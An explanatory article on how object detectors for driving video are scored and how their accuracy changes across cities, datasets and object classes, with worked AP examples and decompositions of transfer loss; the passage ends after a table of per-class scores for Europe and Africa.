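# Do safety evaluations of object detectors carry over to new cities and object classes? Distribution shift in driving video

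## How object detectors are scored on driving video

Object detection is the computer vision task of finding the objects in an image and identifying the class of each. In a vehicle, the detector is a trained model that takes in one frame of video and returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as "car" or "pedestrian" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026), in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, write this output as a set of triples of box, class and score. Driver-assistance and self-driving systems plan their braking and steering partly from the list, so they may not react to an object that never appears on it.

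Researchers test detectors on recorded drives that people have labelled by hand, usually from a small number of cities. The resulting score depends on those recordings and labels, although readers tend to treat it as a fixed property of the detector. Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* that a mismatch between where a detector is trained and where it is used could cause "potentially dangerous performance degradation". Readers need to know how a score was produced to judge how well it applies elsewhere.

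### From boxes to average precision

Scoring starts with ground truth, the boxes and classes that annotators assigned. Most benchmarks treat video as a set of still frames. For its detection task, *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) labels one frame, at the tenth second, from each of 100,000 short videos. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) labels two frames per second.

The next step is to decide whether a predicted box and a labelled box refer to the same object. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and the predicted box is the right size but sits 10 pixels too far to the left, the boxes share 30 pixels of width and together cover 50, so the IoU is 0.6. For a more distant pedestrian only 16 pixels wide, the same 10-pixel error leaves 6 shared pixels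 out of 26, an IoU of 0.23. A common rule requires an IoU of at least 0.5, so the near pedestrian counts as found and the far one as missed.

A typical scoring program goes through the predicted boxes from most to least confident. It matches each box to the labelled object of the same class with the highest IoU, provided that IoU reaches the threshold and the object is not already matched. A matched box is a hit, an unmatched box is a false box, and an unmatched object is a miss. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are hits. Recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector finds, and the miss rate is the share it misses.

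Here is a made-up frame with five labelled pedestrians, A to E, and six predicted boxes.

| Box | Confidence | Best overlap (IoU) | Result at IoU 0.5 | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.84 with A | hit | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.72 with B | hit | 1.00 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | none (a figure on a poster) | false box | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.62 with C | hit | 0.75 | 0.6 |
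| 5 | 0.45 | 0.41 with D | false box | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.57 with E | hit | 0.67 | 0.8 |

Box 5 fits D too loosely to count, so the detector gets two errors, a false box and a miss.

Each row also shows what happens if the vehicle ignores every box below that row's confidence. A strict threshold gives few boxes, nearly all correct; a lenient one finds more people and more posters. Average precision (AP) condenses the whole trade-off into one number, the area under the curve of precision against recall. In the version that Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019) give in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, the paper on the Waymo Open Dataset, the precision at each level of recall is the best one available at that level or any higher one:

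AP = ∫₀¹ max{p(r′) : r′ ≥ r} dr

In the example, precision is 1 over the first two fifths of recall, 0.75 over the third and 0.67 over the fourth. It is 0 over the last fifth, because the detector doesn't find all five people at any threshold. AP is therefore 0.2 × (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.67 + 0) = 0.68. The program repeats this for every class and averages the results to get mAP. If cars scored 0.80 and cyclists 0.50, mAP over the three classes would be 0.66.

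The AP for the same six boxes depends heavily on the IoU threshold. At 0.4, D becomes a hit and AP rises to 0.90. At 0.7, the threshold Sun and colleagues set for vehicles (they set 0.5 for pedestrians), AP falls to 0.40. Another common convention averages AP over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which gives 0.31 for the example. Yu and colleagues followed this convention by using the scoring software of COCO, a general-purpose image collection, and a baseline trained on 30,000 randomly chosen images reached 28.3 out of 100. The camera baseline of Sun and colleagues reached 63.7 for vehicles, or 53.3 when the hardest objects were included. Because the scoring rules differ, these figures don't show which detector is better.

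The nuScenes benchmark scores boxes in three dimensions and counts a match when the centres of the predicted and true boxes are close enough together, instead of using IoU. Caesar and colleagues chose this rule because a small position error can leave a pedestrian's predicted box with no overlap with the true box on the ground. They average the results over distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

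### Why mAP is a poor measure of safety

If pedestrian D, the one the detector missed, is standing in the vehicle's lane while the other four wait at a bus stop 60 metres away, AP is 0.68. If D is at the bus stop and one of the others is in the lane, with the same boxes and overlaps, AP is still 0.68. Every labelled object within a class carries the same weight, and mAP weights every class equally, so a five-point gain in AP for cars, even if it comes from distant parked ones, offsets a five-point loss for pedestrians. Deshmukh and colleagues argue more generally that missing a critical object can matter far more than a small change in average accuracy, and that a single mAP value cannot reflect this.

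A single average also hides how much accuracy can fall with distance. Sun and colleagues built a baseline on lidar, a laser scanner that measures range, which had an overall AP of 63.3 for vehicles. It scored 82.3 within 30 metres, 59.2 between 30 and 50 metres, and 35.7 beyond that. The score within 30 metres probably matters most at city speeds, while the score beyond 50 metres may well matter most on a fast road.

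I think AP is least helpful to an engineer setting a confidence threshold, because a vehicle has to run at one threshold and AP combines results from all of them. At a threshold of 0.5, the vehicle in the example keeps boxes 1 to 4 and finds three of the five pedestrians. Suppose that haze in another city lowers every confidence score by 0.2 and changes nothing else. AP stays at exactly 0.68 because the order of the boxes is the same. But box 4's score falls to 0.40, so the vehicle discards it and the miss rate rises from 40% to 60%. Deshmukh and colleagues describe this kind of drift in real detectors, whose confidence becomes too high or too low in new surroundings by amounts that vary with the class and size of the object.

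AP can also hide a real difference between places. In *Classification Drives Geographic Bias in Street Scene Segmentation*, Nair, Tokas and colleagues (2024) imagine a detector whose boxes overlap buses in Africa by less than 0.2 and buses in Asia by 0.25 to 0.45. The boxes in Asia are better, but both continents get an AP of 0 because no box reaches the 0.5 overlap threshold. For this reason, they use average overlap in their own comparison.

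Recall at the threshold the vehicle uses, reported for each class and distance band, would be more useful for safety, but it still measures only the detector. A safety check is a second mechanism that assesses, during driving, whether the detector's output can be trusted, for instance by raising an alarm when the detector has probably missed an object. With such a check, the important measure is the unflagged miss rate, the share of all objects that the detector misses and the check fails to flag, which mAP does not measure.

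### Where the recordings come from

The scores also depend on which streets the video covers. The table lists the main public datasets and two recent multi-country releases.

| Dataset | Places | Labelled classes | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (2012) | Karlsruhe, Germany | 8 | forward stereo pair on a car |
| Cityscapes (2016) | 50 cities, mostly German | 30 (19 scored) | stereo pair behind the windscreen |
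| Mapillary Vistas (2017) | six continents | 66 or 152, by different counts | phones, action cameras, professional rigs; still images |
| BDD100K (2018) | New York, San Francisco Bay Area, other US regions | 10 with boxes | dashboard cameras of ordinary drivers |
| India Driving Dataset (2018) | Bangalore, Hyderabad and outskirts | 34 | forward camera of a stereo pair |
| nuScenes (2019) | Boston, Singapore | 23 (10 scored) | six cameras, all round |
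| Waymo Open (2019) | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | 3 in camera images, 4 in lidar | five cameras |
| PhysicalAI-Autonomous-Vehicles (2025) | US and 24 EU countries, over 2,500 cities | no hand-labelled classes | seven cameras, all round |
| CROWD (2026) | 238 countries and territories | 80, machine-labelled | assorted dashcams, from YouTube |

The Cityscapes row follows *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016), and the Indian row follows *IDD* (Varma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2018). The places and cameras for KITTI and Mapillary Vistas come from the survey of datasets in *CROWD* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026). Caesar and colleagues list 8 classes for KITTI and 152 for Vistas, but Varma and colleagues count 66 for Vistas.

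Cityscapes and the Indian dataset label every pixel, so their class counts include things like road and sky that detectors don't draw boxes around. Detection studies use far fewer classes. Deshmukh and colleagues count about eight for Cityscapes and three for KITTI.

The two newest releases, PhysicalAI-Autonomous-Vehicles and CROWD, appear to cover a wider geography, but neither supplies ground truth. In October 2025, NVIDIA described the labels in PhysicalAI-Autonomous-Vehicles as machine-generated. NVIDIA's *PhysicalAI Autonomous Vehicles NCore*, a subset of about 1,100 clips from March 2026, adds 3D boxes estimated by software. Alam and colleagues produced the boxes in CROWD with an existing detector, YOLOv11x, and warn users against treating them as validated ground truth. Scoring a new detector against those boxes would reward agreement with YOLOv11x, even where YOLOv11x is wrong.

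Both collections also have uneven geographic coverage, despite the number of countries they include. Half of NVIDIA's clips come from the United States and none from Asia, Africa or South America. In CROWD, 1% of the localities account for 69% of the hours, only 3% of the hours come from Africa, and just over half of all localities have a single segment of video. Both collections are still useful, since researchers could label a sample by hand. But most of the evidence from scoring detectors against human labels comes from a few rich cities plus Bangalore and Hyderabad.

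### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it processes once deployed. Deshmukh and colleagues distinguish five causes, some of them internal to the detector. Three kinds of difference in the data matter most when comparing two cities.

Statisticians call it covariate shift when the images change but the right answer for any given image stays the same. A hatchback on a clear German street looks very different from the same hatchback behind dust and smog in Hyderabad, but any annotator would box both as cars. Varma and colleagues found that models trained on Cityscapes did worse in heavy shadow and low light on Indian roads.

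The mix of classes can change too, which is called label shift. In the lidar training data of Sun and colleagues, San Francisco has about seven labelled pedestrians for every ten vehicles, while Phoenix and Mountain View together have about one for every nine. This alone can change a detector's score. For example, a detector might find 80% of pedestrians and draw ten false pedestrian boxes per hundred frames in every city. If those hundred frames contain 100 pedestrians, 80 of its 90 pedestrian boxes are correct, a precision of 89%. If they contain 10, only 8 of 18 are correct, or 44%. In the extreme case, the new city has a class the old one lacked. Auto-rickshaws are common in Indian traffic, but a detector trained on the Cityscapes classes has no label for them.

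Finally, labelling rules can differ between projects. Nair and colleagues suggest that annotators might label the minibuses common in African cities "bus" in one project and "car" in another. A detector that follows one project's rules then scores lower under the other's, even if its boxes are perfect.

These shifts usually occur together, so the size of a drop in mAP between two cities doesn't show how much each shift contributed.

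### The ladder of claims

How much a test result can support a claim about a detector's performance in a given place depends on how the test frames relate to that place. Such claims can have four scopes, from narrowest to broadest: the test frames themselves, the city where they were recorded, similar cities, and any city.

A claim about these frames requires only counting. For example, "The detector found 80 of the 100 labelled cyclists" is true if the labels are right and the matching rule is stated.

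A claim about a detector's performance in a city requires frames that represent the city's traffic, but benchmarks often select frames for other purposes. Caesar and colleagues drove in two districts of Boston and three of Singapore, then picked 1,000 "interesting" scenes by hand, favouring dense traffic, rare objects and dangerous situations. This is a sensible way to build a hard test but a bad way to estimate a miss rate for Boston, because nobody knows how often such scenes occur there. Sun and colleagues took their 150 test scenes from an area they had kept out of training, so a detector at least can't score higher because it has already seen the streets.

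To estimate how well a detector will work in similar new cities, testers have to hold out whole cities. Cordts and colleagues put each finely labelled Cityscapes city entirely in the training, validation or test set. They also checked whether the choice of city mattered by training a network on the validation images and testing it on groups of test images. Accuracy varied by less than 1.5 points across small and large cities, east and west, and north and south. Season mattered more, with images from the end of the year scoring 3.8 points above the full test set. The network was labelling pixels rather than drawing boxes, but the result is encouraging for transfer between similar cities. "Similar" here means in or next to Germany, filmed with one type of camera from spring to autumn, without heavy rain or snow. Describing similarity in this way is difficult because, as Truetsch and colleagues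 point out, existing labels may not record changes in infrastructure or in how objects look.

A claim meant to hold for any city would need labelled frames from a broad sample of the world's cities, which no dataset in the table provides. Mapillary Vistas comes closest. Nair and colleagues could locate 10,547 of the 20,000 images in its training and validation sets, spread over 87 countries. Because some countries, including Uganda and Mozambique, had only one image each, they could make comparisons only between continents, and the data can't give a miss rate for a city such as Kampala.

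## What happens to detection scores in a city the detector was not trained on

When researchers train a detector in one place and test it in another, its score usually falls. In published experiments, the drop ranges from a point or two to more than 70 points on a 100-point scale. This range is too wide to predict a detector's score in a new city by subtracting a standard amount from its score in the old one.

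### Splitting a drop into difficulty and transfer loss

Suppose a detector trained in a source city S scores 60 there and 45 in a target city T. Some of the 15-point drop may occur because T has denser traffic or more distant objects, which would also lower the score of a detector trained in T. To separate this effect from the effect of training in a different city, an evaluation also needs the score of a detector of the same design trained and tested in T.

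Write A(X,Y) for the score of a detector trained in city X and tested in city Y. Then

A(S,S) − A(S,T) = [A(S,S) − A(T,T)] + [A(T,T) − A(S,T)]

The first bracket is target difficulty, the part of the drop that remains even for a locally trained detector. The second is transfer loss, the part that local training would avoid. The equation always holds because A(T,T) cancels. If the locally trained detector in the example scores 50, 10 points of the 15-point drop are target difficulty and 5 are transfer loss.

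Separating transfer loss from difficulty helps an engineer choose a remedy. Labelled video from T can reduce transfer loss, but addressing difficulty requires a better sensor, a better detector or a narrower operating domain. A pedestrian in T faces a detector that scores 45 whatever the cause, so a safety claim about T rests on A(S,T). The other scores help explain that result.

Sun and colleagues measured all the scores needed for this split on the Waymo data. They treated San Francisco as one area and combined Phoenix and Mountain View into a second, suburban one. They trained a lidar detector in each area and tested each detector in both. They scored the detectors by APH, which is average precision weighted by heading. A hit counts in full if the predicted box points the same way as the object, and counts for less as the angle between them grows, down to zero for a box that faces backwards.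 The scores include the hardest objects, a setting the benchmark calls LEVEL_2.

For vehicles, the detector trained in San Francisco scored 49.2 in San Francisco and 36.7 in the suburbs, a drop of 12.5 points. The detector trained in the suburbs scored 44.0 there. So 5.2 points of the drop came from the suburbs being harder, and 7.3 came from training the detector in a different place.

The opposite direction shows how misleading a simple before-and-after comparison can be. The suburban detector scored 42.5 in San Francisco, only 1.5 points below its home score, so it seems to have transferred almost perfectly. But vehicles in San Francisco were easier to detect, and the local detector reached 49.2 there. The transfer loss was 6.7 points, nearly as large as in the other direction, and an easier test set hid most of it. (In their text, Sun and colleagues give the two losses as 8.0 and 7.6,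 but the scores in their table yield 7.3 and 6.7.)

When detecting pedestrians in San Francisco, the detector trained in the suburbs scored 17.9 points below the one trained locally. In the suburbs, the San Francisco detector did about as well as the local one. The San Francisco training data had 2.0 million pedestrian labels, while the suburban data had 210,000. The suburban detector may therefore have done poorly in San Francisco because pedestrians there looked different, or because it had seen too few pedestrians of any kind.

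The shortage of pedestrian labels also weakens the San Francisco detector's good result in the suburbs. The local detector was a weak baseline because it had so few pedestrians to learn from, and one trained on ten times as many examples might have easily beaten the San Francisco detector. The vehicle results are more trustworthy because the two areas had closer label counts, about 2.9 million and 1.9 million.

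A local detector trained on too little data makes transfer loss look smaller, and the target city look harder, than they are. The cleanest remedy is to train the local and source detectors on equal amounts of data. If the target city has few labelled images, researchers can replace some of the source training images with the same number of target images, then test on the remaining target images. A detector trained on this mix has to work in both cities and may score lower than a local detector with enough training data, so this method tends to underestimate transfer loss.

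### Two recent tests that each lack a score

Most cross-city tests don't include every score in the equation. A prominent recent example is Track 6 of the 2026 AI City Challenge, a competition in analysing traffic video. Milestone Systems, a video software company, organised the track with NVIDIA and the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid. Teams trained detectors on about 13,000 frames from a US city, with about 150,000 labelled objects in ten classes. The hidden test set also included frames from a European city.

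Milestone Systems' *What happens when traffic AI model meets a new city?* (2026) reports a reference detector's scores for each city, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | US city | European city | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP at IoU 0.5 | 0.685 | 0.398 | 42% |
| mAP (IoU 0.5 to 0.95) | 0.517 | 0.294 | 43% |
| Large objects only | 0.639 | 0.404 | 37% |
| Small objects only | 0.094 | 0.042 | 55% |

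These large drops were measured on fixed traffic cameras, not dashcams. A traffic camera may hang high over a wide junction in one city and low over a narrow street in another, so changing city can also change the viewpoint, whereas a dashcam always looks along the road from roughly windscreen height. A vehicle's detector might therefore lose less than 43%, or it might lose more for reasons that don't affect a fixed camera.

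The comparison also has no detector trained in the European city, so it can't show how much of the 43% drop is transfer loss. Milestone Systems gives the example of a pedestrian who is large and unobstructed at an open junction, but small and half hidden by parked cars on a narrower street. A locally trained detector would also do worse on the second pedestrian. The company nevertheless concludes that the model "never learned to handle conditions outside its training data", which treats the whole drop as transfer loss. It has a commercial interest in that reading because it offers video and services for training on local footage.

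The score for small objects fell by the largest proportion, from 0.094 to 0.042. A safety engineer may worry more about the 0.094, since the detector was already poor at small objects in the city it was trained on.

Most of the loss in Europe must have come from crude errors, such as missed objects, wrong classes, false boxes or badly misplaced ones. The table shows that the score at the lenient threshold of 0.5 fell by almost the same share as the average over stricter thresholds. If the detector had found the same objects and only drawn looser boxes, the score at 0.5 would have fallen by a smaller share than the average.

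In *CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) used nuScenes data to test a vehicle-camera detector in a new city. They trained the detector, which predicts 3D boxes from camera images alone, on three districts of Singapore and tested it in Boston's Seaport area, where traffic drives on the other side of the road. It reached an mAP of 10.18 in Boston, compared with 16.45 for the same design trained on both cities. The 6.27-point difference is an estimate of transfer loss. The paper gives no score for the detector in Singapore, so the total drop between the cities and the difficulty of the Boston data are unknown.

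Their estimate is also confounded by training set size, because the detector trained on both cities had 28,130 samples and the Singapore detector had 12,435. Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of how much the extra data mattered. They trained a detector on real Singapore data plus synthetic images, then repeated the training with less real data. Halving the real data lowered the score in Boston from 13.06 to 12.49, and keeping only a fifth lowered it to 11.18, or between 0.6 and 1 point for each doubling of the data. At that rate, going from 12,435 samples to 28,130 would add about 1 point, leaving about 5 points attributable to training on Boston data. The synthetic images may have partly made up for the missing real data, so the true effect of data size could be larger.

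### From Germany to the United States

The largest transfer losses come from an older study of 3D detection, *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020). Wang, Chen and colleagues trained a lidar detector called PointRCNN separately on each of five datasets and tested every version on all five. The datasets were KITTI (Germany), Waymo, nuScenes, Lyft (Palo Alto) and Argoverse (Miami and Pittsburgh). They scored only cars and counted a detection as correct if its 3D box overlapped the true one with an IoU above 0.7.

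The table shows the decomposition for two of their pairs and for the vehicle results of Sun and colleagues. The KITTI rows cover cars within 70 metres that are no more than partly hidden. For fully visible cars within 30 metres, the drop from KITTI to Waymo was even larger, at 70.6 points. The two studies used different measures, so their rows are only roughly comparable.

| Trained in → tested in | A(S,S) | A(S,T) | A(T,T) | Drop | Target difficulty | Transfer loss |
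|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco → suburbs | 49.2 | 36.7 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| Suburbs → San Francisco | 44.0 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 1.5 | −5.2 | 6.7 |
| KITTI → Waymo | 68.9 | 12.3 | 67.9 | 56.6 | 1.0 | 55.6 |
| KITTI → nuScenes | 68.9 | 8.3 | 21.2 | 60.6 | 47.7 | 12.9 |

The German detector lost about the same amount on Waymo and on nuScenes. On Waymo, almost all of the drop was transfer loss. On nuScenes, it was mostly target difficulty, since even the local detector scored only 21.2. Wang and colleagues suspect the lidar, which had 32 beams in nuScenes and 64 in KITTI. With 32 beams, a distant car returns very few points. Target difficulty can therefore depend on the recording vehicle's sensor as well as on the streets.

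To find out why the transfer loss on Waymo was so large, Wang and colleagues checked whether the detectors missed foreign cars or boxed them badly. They tested all five versions on KITTI and gradually relaxed the IoU threshold. Below about 0.4, the versions trained elsewhere did as well as the one trained on KITTI, so they had found the German cars. The researchers then resized every predicted box that overlapped a real car to that car's true size, without changing the box's position or direction. This raised the Waymo-trained detector's score on KITTI from 13.2 to 60.6, not far below the KITTI-trained detector's 68.9. The same change raised the KITTI-trained detector's score on Waymo from 12.3 to 63.0.

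The boxes were the wrong size because the detectors had learned car sizes from the country where their training data was recorded. A lidar scans only the near side of a car, so the detector has to estimate the rest from the cars it was trained on. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a Ford pickup about 5 metres long, and the best-selling one in Germany was the Volkswagen Golf, at about 4 metres. Suppose a detector centres its box perfectly on the pickup but makes it 20% too short, 10% too narrow and 10% too low. The IoU is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.65, which is too low to count as a detection.

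A vehicle may still brake for a pickup whose predicted bounding box is a metre too short, so the 55.6-point drop in detection score overstates the danger. The error matters more when the vehicle has to pass close to the pickup.

Wang and colleagues also found a correction that needs no labelled scenes from the target dataset. They calculated the difference between the average car sizes in the two datasets, and they suggest that registration or sales figures could supply the target average. They added this difference to every car box in the source training data, rescaled the lidar points inside to fit, and briefly trained the detector further on the altered scenes. The German detector's score on Waymo rose from 12.3 to 49.4. Adding the size difference to the detector's finished boxes instead raised the score only to 13.1, and in the other direction it cut the score from 13.2 to 3.7. The detector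 had already adjusted its boxes partway towards the new sizes, so adding the full difference overshot.

Further training on ten labelled Waymo scenes raised the score even more, to 55.3. This suggests that anyone who can't train a full local detector can still estimate the minimum transfer loss at low cost by training further on a few labelled local scenes. If ten local scenes recover 43 points, at least 43 points of the original drop were transfer loss.

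Differences in car size can explain lower scores only for cars, and only when detectors are scored on 3D boxes with a strict threshold. A longer car should cause much less trouble for a detector that draws 2D boxes on an image, because the edges the detector has to mark are usually visible. The Track 6 detector drew 2D boxes, and its scores fell just as much at the lenient threshold, so the drop needs another explanation.

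### A small drop from New York to California

The best candidate for a counterexample to the drop in scores found by other studies uses dashcam images from BDD100K. Researchers trained a network on 53,277 images from New York and tested it on 9,477 from California. Its accuracy was 87.9% on New York images not used in training and 86.9% on the Californian ones, with nearly identical results across three training runs. A drop of only one percentage point across the continent may mean that the other studies exaggerated the problem.

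But the network was an image classifier, not a detector. It predicted whether each image contained a bicycle, a bus, a car, a motorcycle, a pedestrian, a rider, a traffic light, a traffic sign or a truck. It did not have to count or locate these objects, so in an image with twelve pedestrians, it could get full credit for "pedestrian" by recognizing only one.

Average accuracy also barely reflects failures on rare objects. If motorcycles appear in 3 of every 100 images, a network that never reports one is still right about motorcycles in 97% of images. It could therefore stop detecting motorcycles in a new city with almost no effect on average accuracy. The measure is also insensitive to conditions that trouble detectors. In a companion experiment, a network trained on images from a mix of hours scored slightly higher on images taken outside daytime (89.7%) than on mixed ones (87.1%). The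 researchers attributed this to the task, because noticing tail lights is easier than drawing an accurate box around a dark car.

The experiment also had no network trained in California for comparison. The one-point drop therefore combines the effect of transfer with any difference in scene difficulty. Easier scenes could have partly offset a larger transfer loss, as San Francisco's vehicles did for the suburban detector.

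The result suggests that the ability to recognise roughly what is in a street scene carries over well between two American regions filmed with similar cameras. It does not show whether a detector would find the same share of pedestrians in both regions, and the researchers concluded that detection and segmentation would better test the effect of a change of place.

### Why some gaps are larger than others

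Differences in task explain part of the spread. Many detectors first propose candidate regions, then classify each one and refine its box. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that if no candidate covers an object, the later stages can't recover it, however well they have adapted to the new city. A network that answers yes-or-no questions about a whole image, such as whether it contains a car, can miss some of the visible cars and still answer correctly.

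The transfer loss also depends on how precise the boxes must be. The German detector's loss on Waymo was 55.6 points for full 3D boxes. When Wang and colleagues compared the boxes only as seen from above, which ignores errors in height, the loss fell to 42.0 points.

Testing a detector on another project's dataset changes the sensor and labelling rules as well as the city, so the effect of the city itself may be smaller than the headline results suggest. Sun and colleagues compared areas within a single dataset and found that vehicle detection scores fell by about 7 points. Wang and colleagues compared datasets from different companies, recorded with different lidars. Their Lyft detector, trained in Palo Alto, scored 14.7 points lower on Waymo than a detector trained on Waymo, even though Palo Alto borders Mountain View, one of Waymo's own cities. Their Argoverse detector, trained in Miami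 and Pittsburgh, scored 32.8 points lower. The two studies used different detectors and scoring rules, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but moving to a neighbouring town with a new sensor seems to have lowered scores at least as much as moving from San Francisco to the suburbs with the same sensor.

Varied training data probably helps, but the datasets also differ in other ways. KITTI covers one mid-sized German city and its surroundings, in clear weather and daylight, and the detector trained on it usually transferred worst. The detector trained on nuScenes, which covers two countries and several kinds of weather, scored 30.8 on Waymo, well above its 21.2 on nuScenes itself. But Wang and colleagues trained on 3,712 scenes from KITTI and between 11,000 and 13,200 from each of the other datasets. KITTI's lack of variety, its small training set and its small cars could each have contributed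 to the poor transfer.

Measuring each stage of the detector separately can show which of these causes is at work. Deshmukh and colleagues recommend reporting three measurements for the target city, namely the share of real objects that at least one candidate region covers, how accurately the detector classifies objects when given the true boxes, and the average position error of correct detections. In the German case, these measurements would have revealed the badly sized boxes immediately. None of the cross-city studies described so far reported all three.

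### Training methods meant to close the gap

Much of the earlier research on this problem assumed that engineers could collect images from the target city before training. In *Towards Domain Generalization in Object Detection*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark for cases where they can't, with test data from sources the detector was not trained on. They found that existing methods for generalising to unseen data, mostly designed for classifying whole images, failed on this benchmark.

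One proposed explanation for a detector's failures in a new city is that it learned accidental associations between objects and their surroundings. If nearly all the pedestrians in the training images are on pavements, a detector may learn to use the pavement as evidence of a person, and then miss someone standing in the road. The researchers who proposed this explanation also developed a method that gives candidate regions different weights during training, so that features of the object and features of its surroundings no longer occur together. They report that it outperformed the alternatives.

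When unlabelled images of the target city are available, a common approach is to train the detector so that its internal features are similar for both cities. Deshmukh and colleagues warn that this may also blur the difference between objects and background, which lowers recall and makes boxes less accurate.

Qian and colleagues instead generated new training images. Their system, CityGen, starts from a labelled Singapore scene and keeps its lanes and 3D boxes fixed, so the labels stay valid. It then redraws the scene to look like Boston, guided by text descriptions that another model wrote from unlabelled Boston footage. Training first on these images and then on real Singapore data raised the detector's score in Boston from 10.18 to 13.06, which closes almost half of the gap between the original score and that of the detector trained on both cities.

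The local footage was important, since the detector scored 11.24 when the descriptions came from Singapore instead, no better than the 11.39 it scored with ordinary image augmentation. Qian and colleagues also tried five earlier image generators, and with two of them the detector scored slightly lower than it did with no synthetic data.

Pham, Ho and colleagues (2026) won Track 6 without any footage of the European city, reaching an mAP of 47.53 against 42.81 for the runner-up. They describe their method in *Rethinking Pre-Training and Augmentation for Zero-Shot Cross-City Object Detection*. The organisers kept all the data hidden, so teams submitted programs that trained detectors on the organisers' computers.

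Pham and colleagues first trained their detector on 40,000 images from other traffic collections. Those collections define their classes differently, so the team replaced every label with a single class, "object". This let the detector learn what road users look like from many viewpoints without reconciling "car", "van" and "vehicle". The team then trained it on the American city's data to recognize the ten competition classes. The table shows how the score changed from the baseline to the winning version.

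| Version | mAP on the full test set | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest model, 384-pixel images, 8 passes through the data | 23.24 | |
| The same model and image size, 1 pass | 26.72 | 3.48 |
| Largest model, 880-pixel images, 1 pass | 34.31 | 7.59 |
| 5 passes, with lightly altered copies of the images | 39.30 | 4.99 |
| Pre-training on 40,000 traffic images | 42.04 | 2.74 |
| Lower confidence threshold | 42.17 | 0.13 |
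| 2,400-pixel images at test time | 46.29 | 4.12 |
| 1,080-pixel images in training | 47.53 | 1.24 |

About 13 points of the 24-point gain came from using a larger model and sharper images, which would probably raise scores in any city, including the one the detector was trained on. The special pre-training added fewer than 3 points.

Pham and colleagues argue that more pre-training images steadily improve the score, but on the full test set the version pre-trained on 25,000 images scored 42.28, slightly more than the one pre-trained on 40,000. They also tried removing all colour from the images, so that the detector couldn't rely on the tint of a particular camera or street lamp. This raised the score by 0.9 points at one image size but did not raise it at another. Differences this small are hard to interpret, because the scores sometimes changed sharply for no obvious reason. For example,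 training on 960-pixel images gave 42.95, well below the results for both 880 and 1,080 pixels.

A larger problem is that the score of 47.53 combines results from both cities. Pham and colleagues state that the test images come from the training city and the new one, and Milestone Systems confirms that the rankings used this full hidden benchmark. The score therefore can't be compared directly with the reference detector's 0.294 (29.4 on the same scale), which covers only the new, European city. If the cities had equal weight, an overall score of about 47.5 could mean 50 in the American training city and 45 in the European one, so the winning entry would have nearly closed the gap between them. It could also mean 65 and 30, in which case the entry would have barely improved on the reference detector in the European city.

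The organisers would have to publish each team's score by city to settle the question. A detector trained on the European city's own footage would then show how much transfer loss there was to remove.

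## Why some object classes transfer worse than others

In a new place, a detector can keep almost all its accuracy on cars but lose most of it on buses. An average over classes, such as mAP, hides this difference. Nair and colleagues measured it across six continents and traced much of it to models that find an object but give it the wrong class.

### Accuracy by class on six continents

The six models were all trained on the mostly German images of Cityscapes and tested on the 10,547 Mapillary Vistas images with known locations. Two are detectors that draw boxes. The other four do instance segmentation, which means they trace the outline of each object pixel by pixel, and drawing a box around the outline makes their output comparable with a detector's. The test covered the seven classes that both datasets label (person, rider, car, bus, truck, motorcycle and bicycle) and left out objects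 that filled less than 0.01% of the image.

For each labelled object, Nair and colleagues took the prediction of the same class that overlapped it most and recorded the IoU. If the model had made no such prediction, they recorded 0. The average is the class's continent-IoU:

continent-IoU = (1/N) × Σ (best IoU for each object), over the N labelled objects of one class on one continent

Unlike AP, this measure can still show a difference in performance between two continents when every box falls below the overlap threshold. But it averages only over real objects, so a model that also detected dozens of nonexistent buses would get the same score.

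Scores for people and cars were almost the same in every region. A segmentation model built on Swin-L, a large image network, scored from 0.55 in Africa to 0.59 in Europe on people, and between 0.71 and 0.75 on cars. Its score on buses fell from 0.43 in Europe to 0.28 in North America and 0.17 in Africa.

The model often labelled African buses and trucks as cars. Many African buses are minibuses, which resemble large European cars and vans. The model also misclassified motorcycles in Africa and Asia as bicycles, because many of these motorcycles have thin wheels.

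To measure how much this confusion lowers scores, the researchers rescored the models with similar classes merged. Suppose a model traces a bus with an IoU of 0.6 but calls it a car. Ordinary scoring gives the bus 0, because no predicted bus overlaps it. The rescoring puts cars, buses and trucks into one four-wheeled class, in both the labels and the predictions. The traced shape now matches, and its 0.6 is credited to the original bus class. The researchers also merged motorcycles with bicycles, and people with riders. The predicted shapes don't change, so a higher score means the model had found the object but misnamed it.

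The table gives the Swin-L model's scores in Europe and Africa before and after merging.

| Class | Europe | Africa | Gap | Europe, merged | Africa, merged | Gap, merged | Labelled objects in Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 833 |
| Car | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 1,090 |
| Bus | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 80 |
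| Truck | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 84 |
| Motorcycle | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 128 |
| Rider | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 127 |
| Bicycle | 0.46 | 0.51 | −0.05 | 0.47 | 0.51 | −0.04 | 24 |

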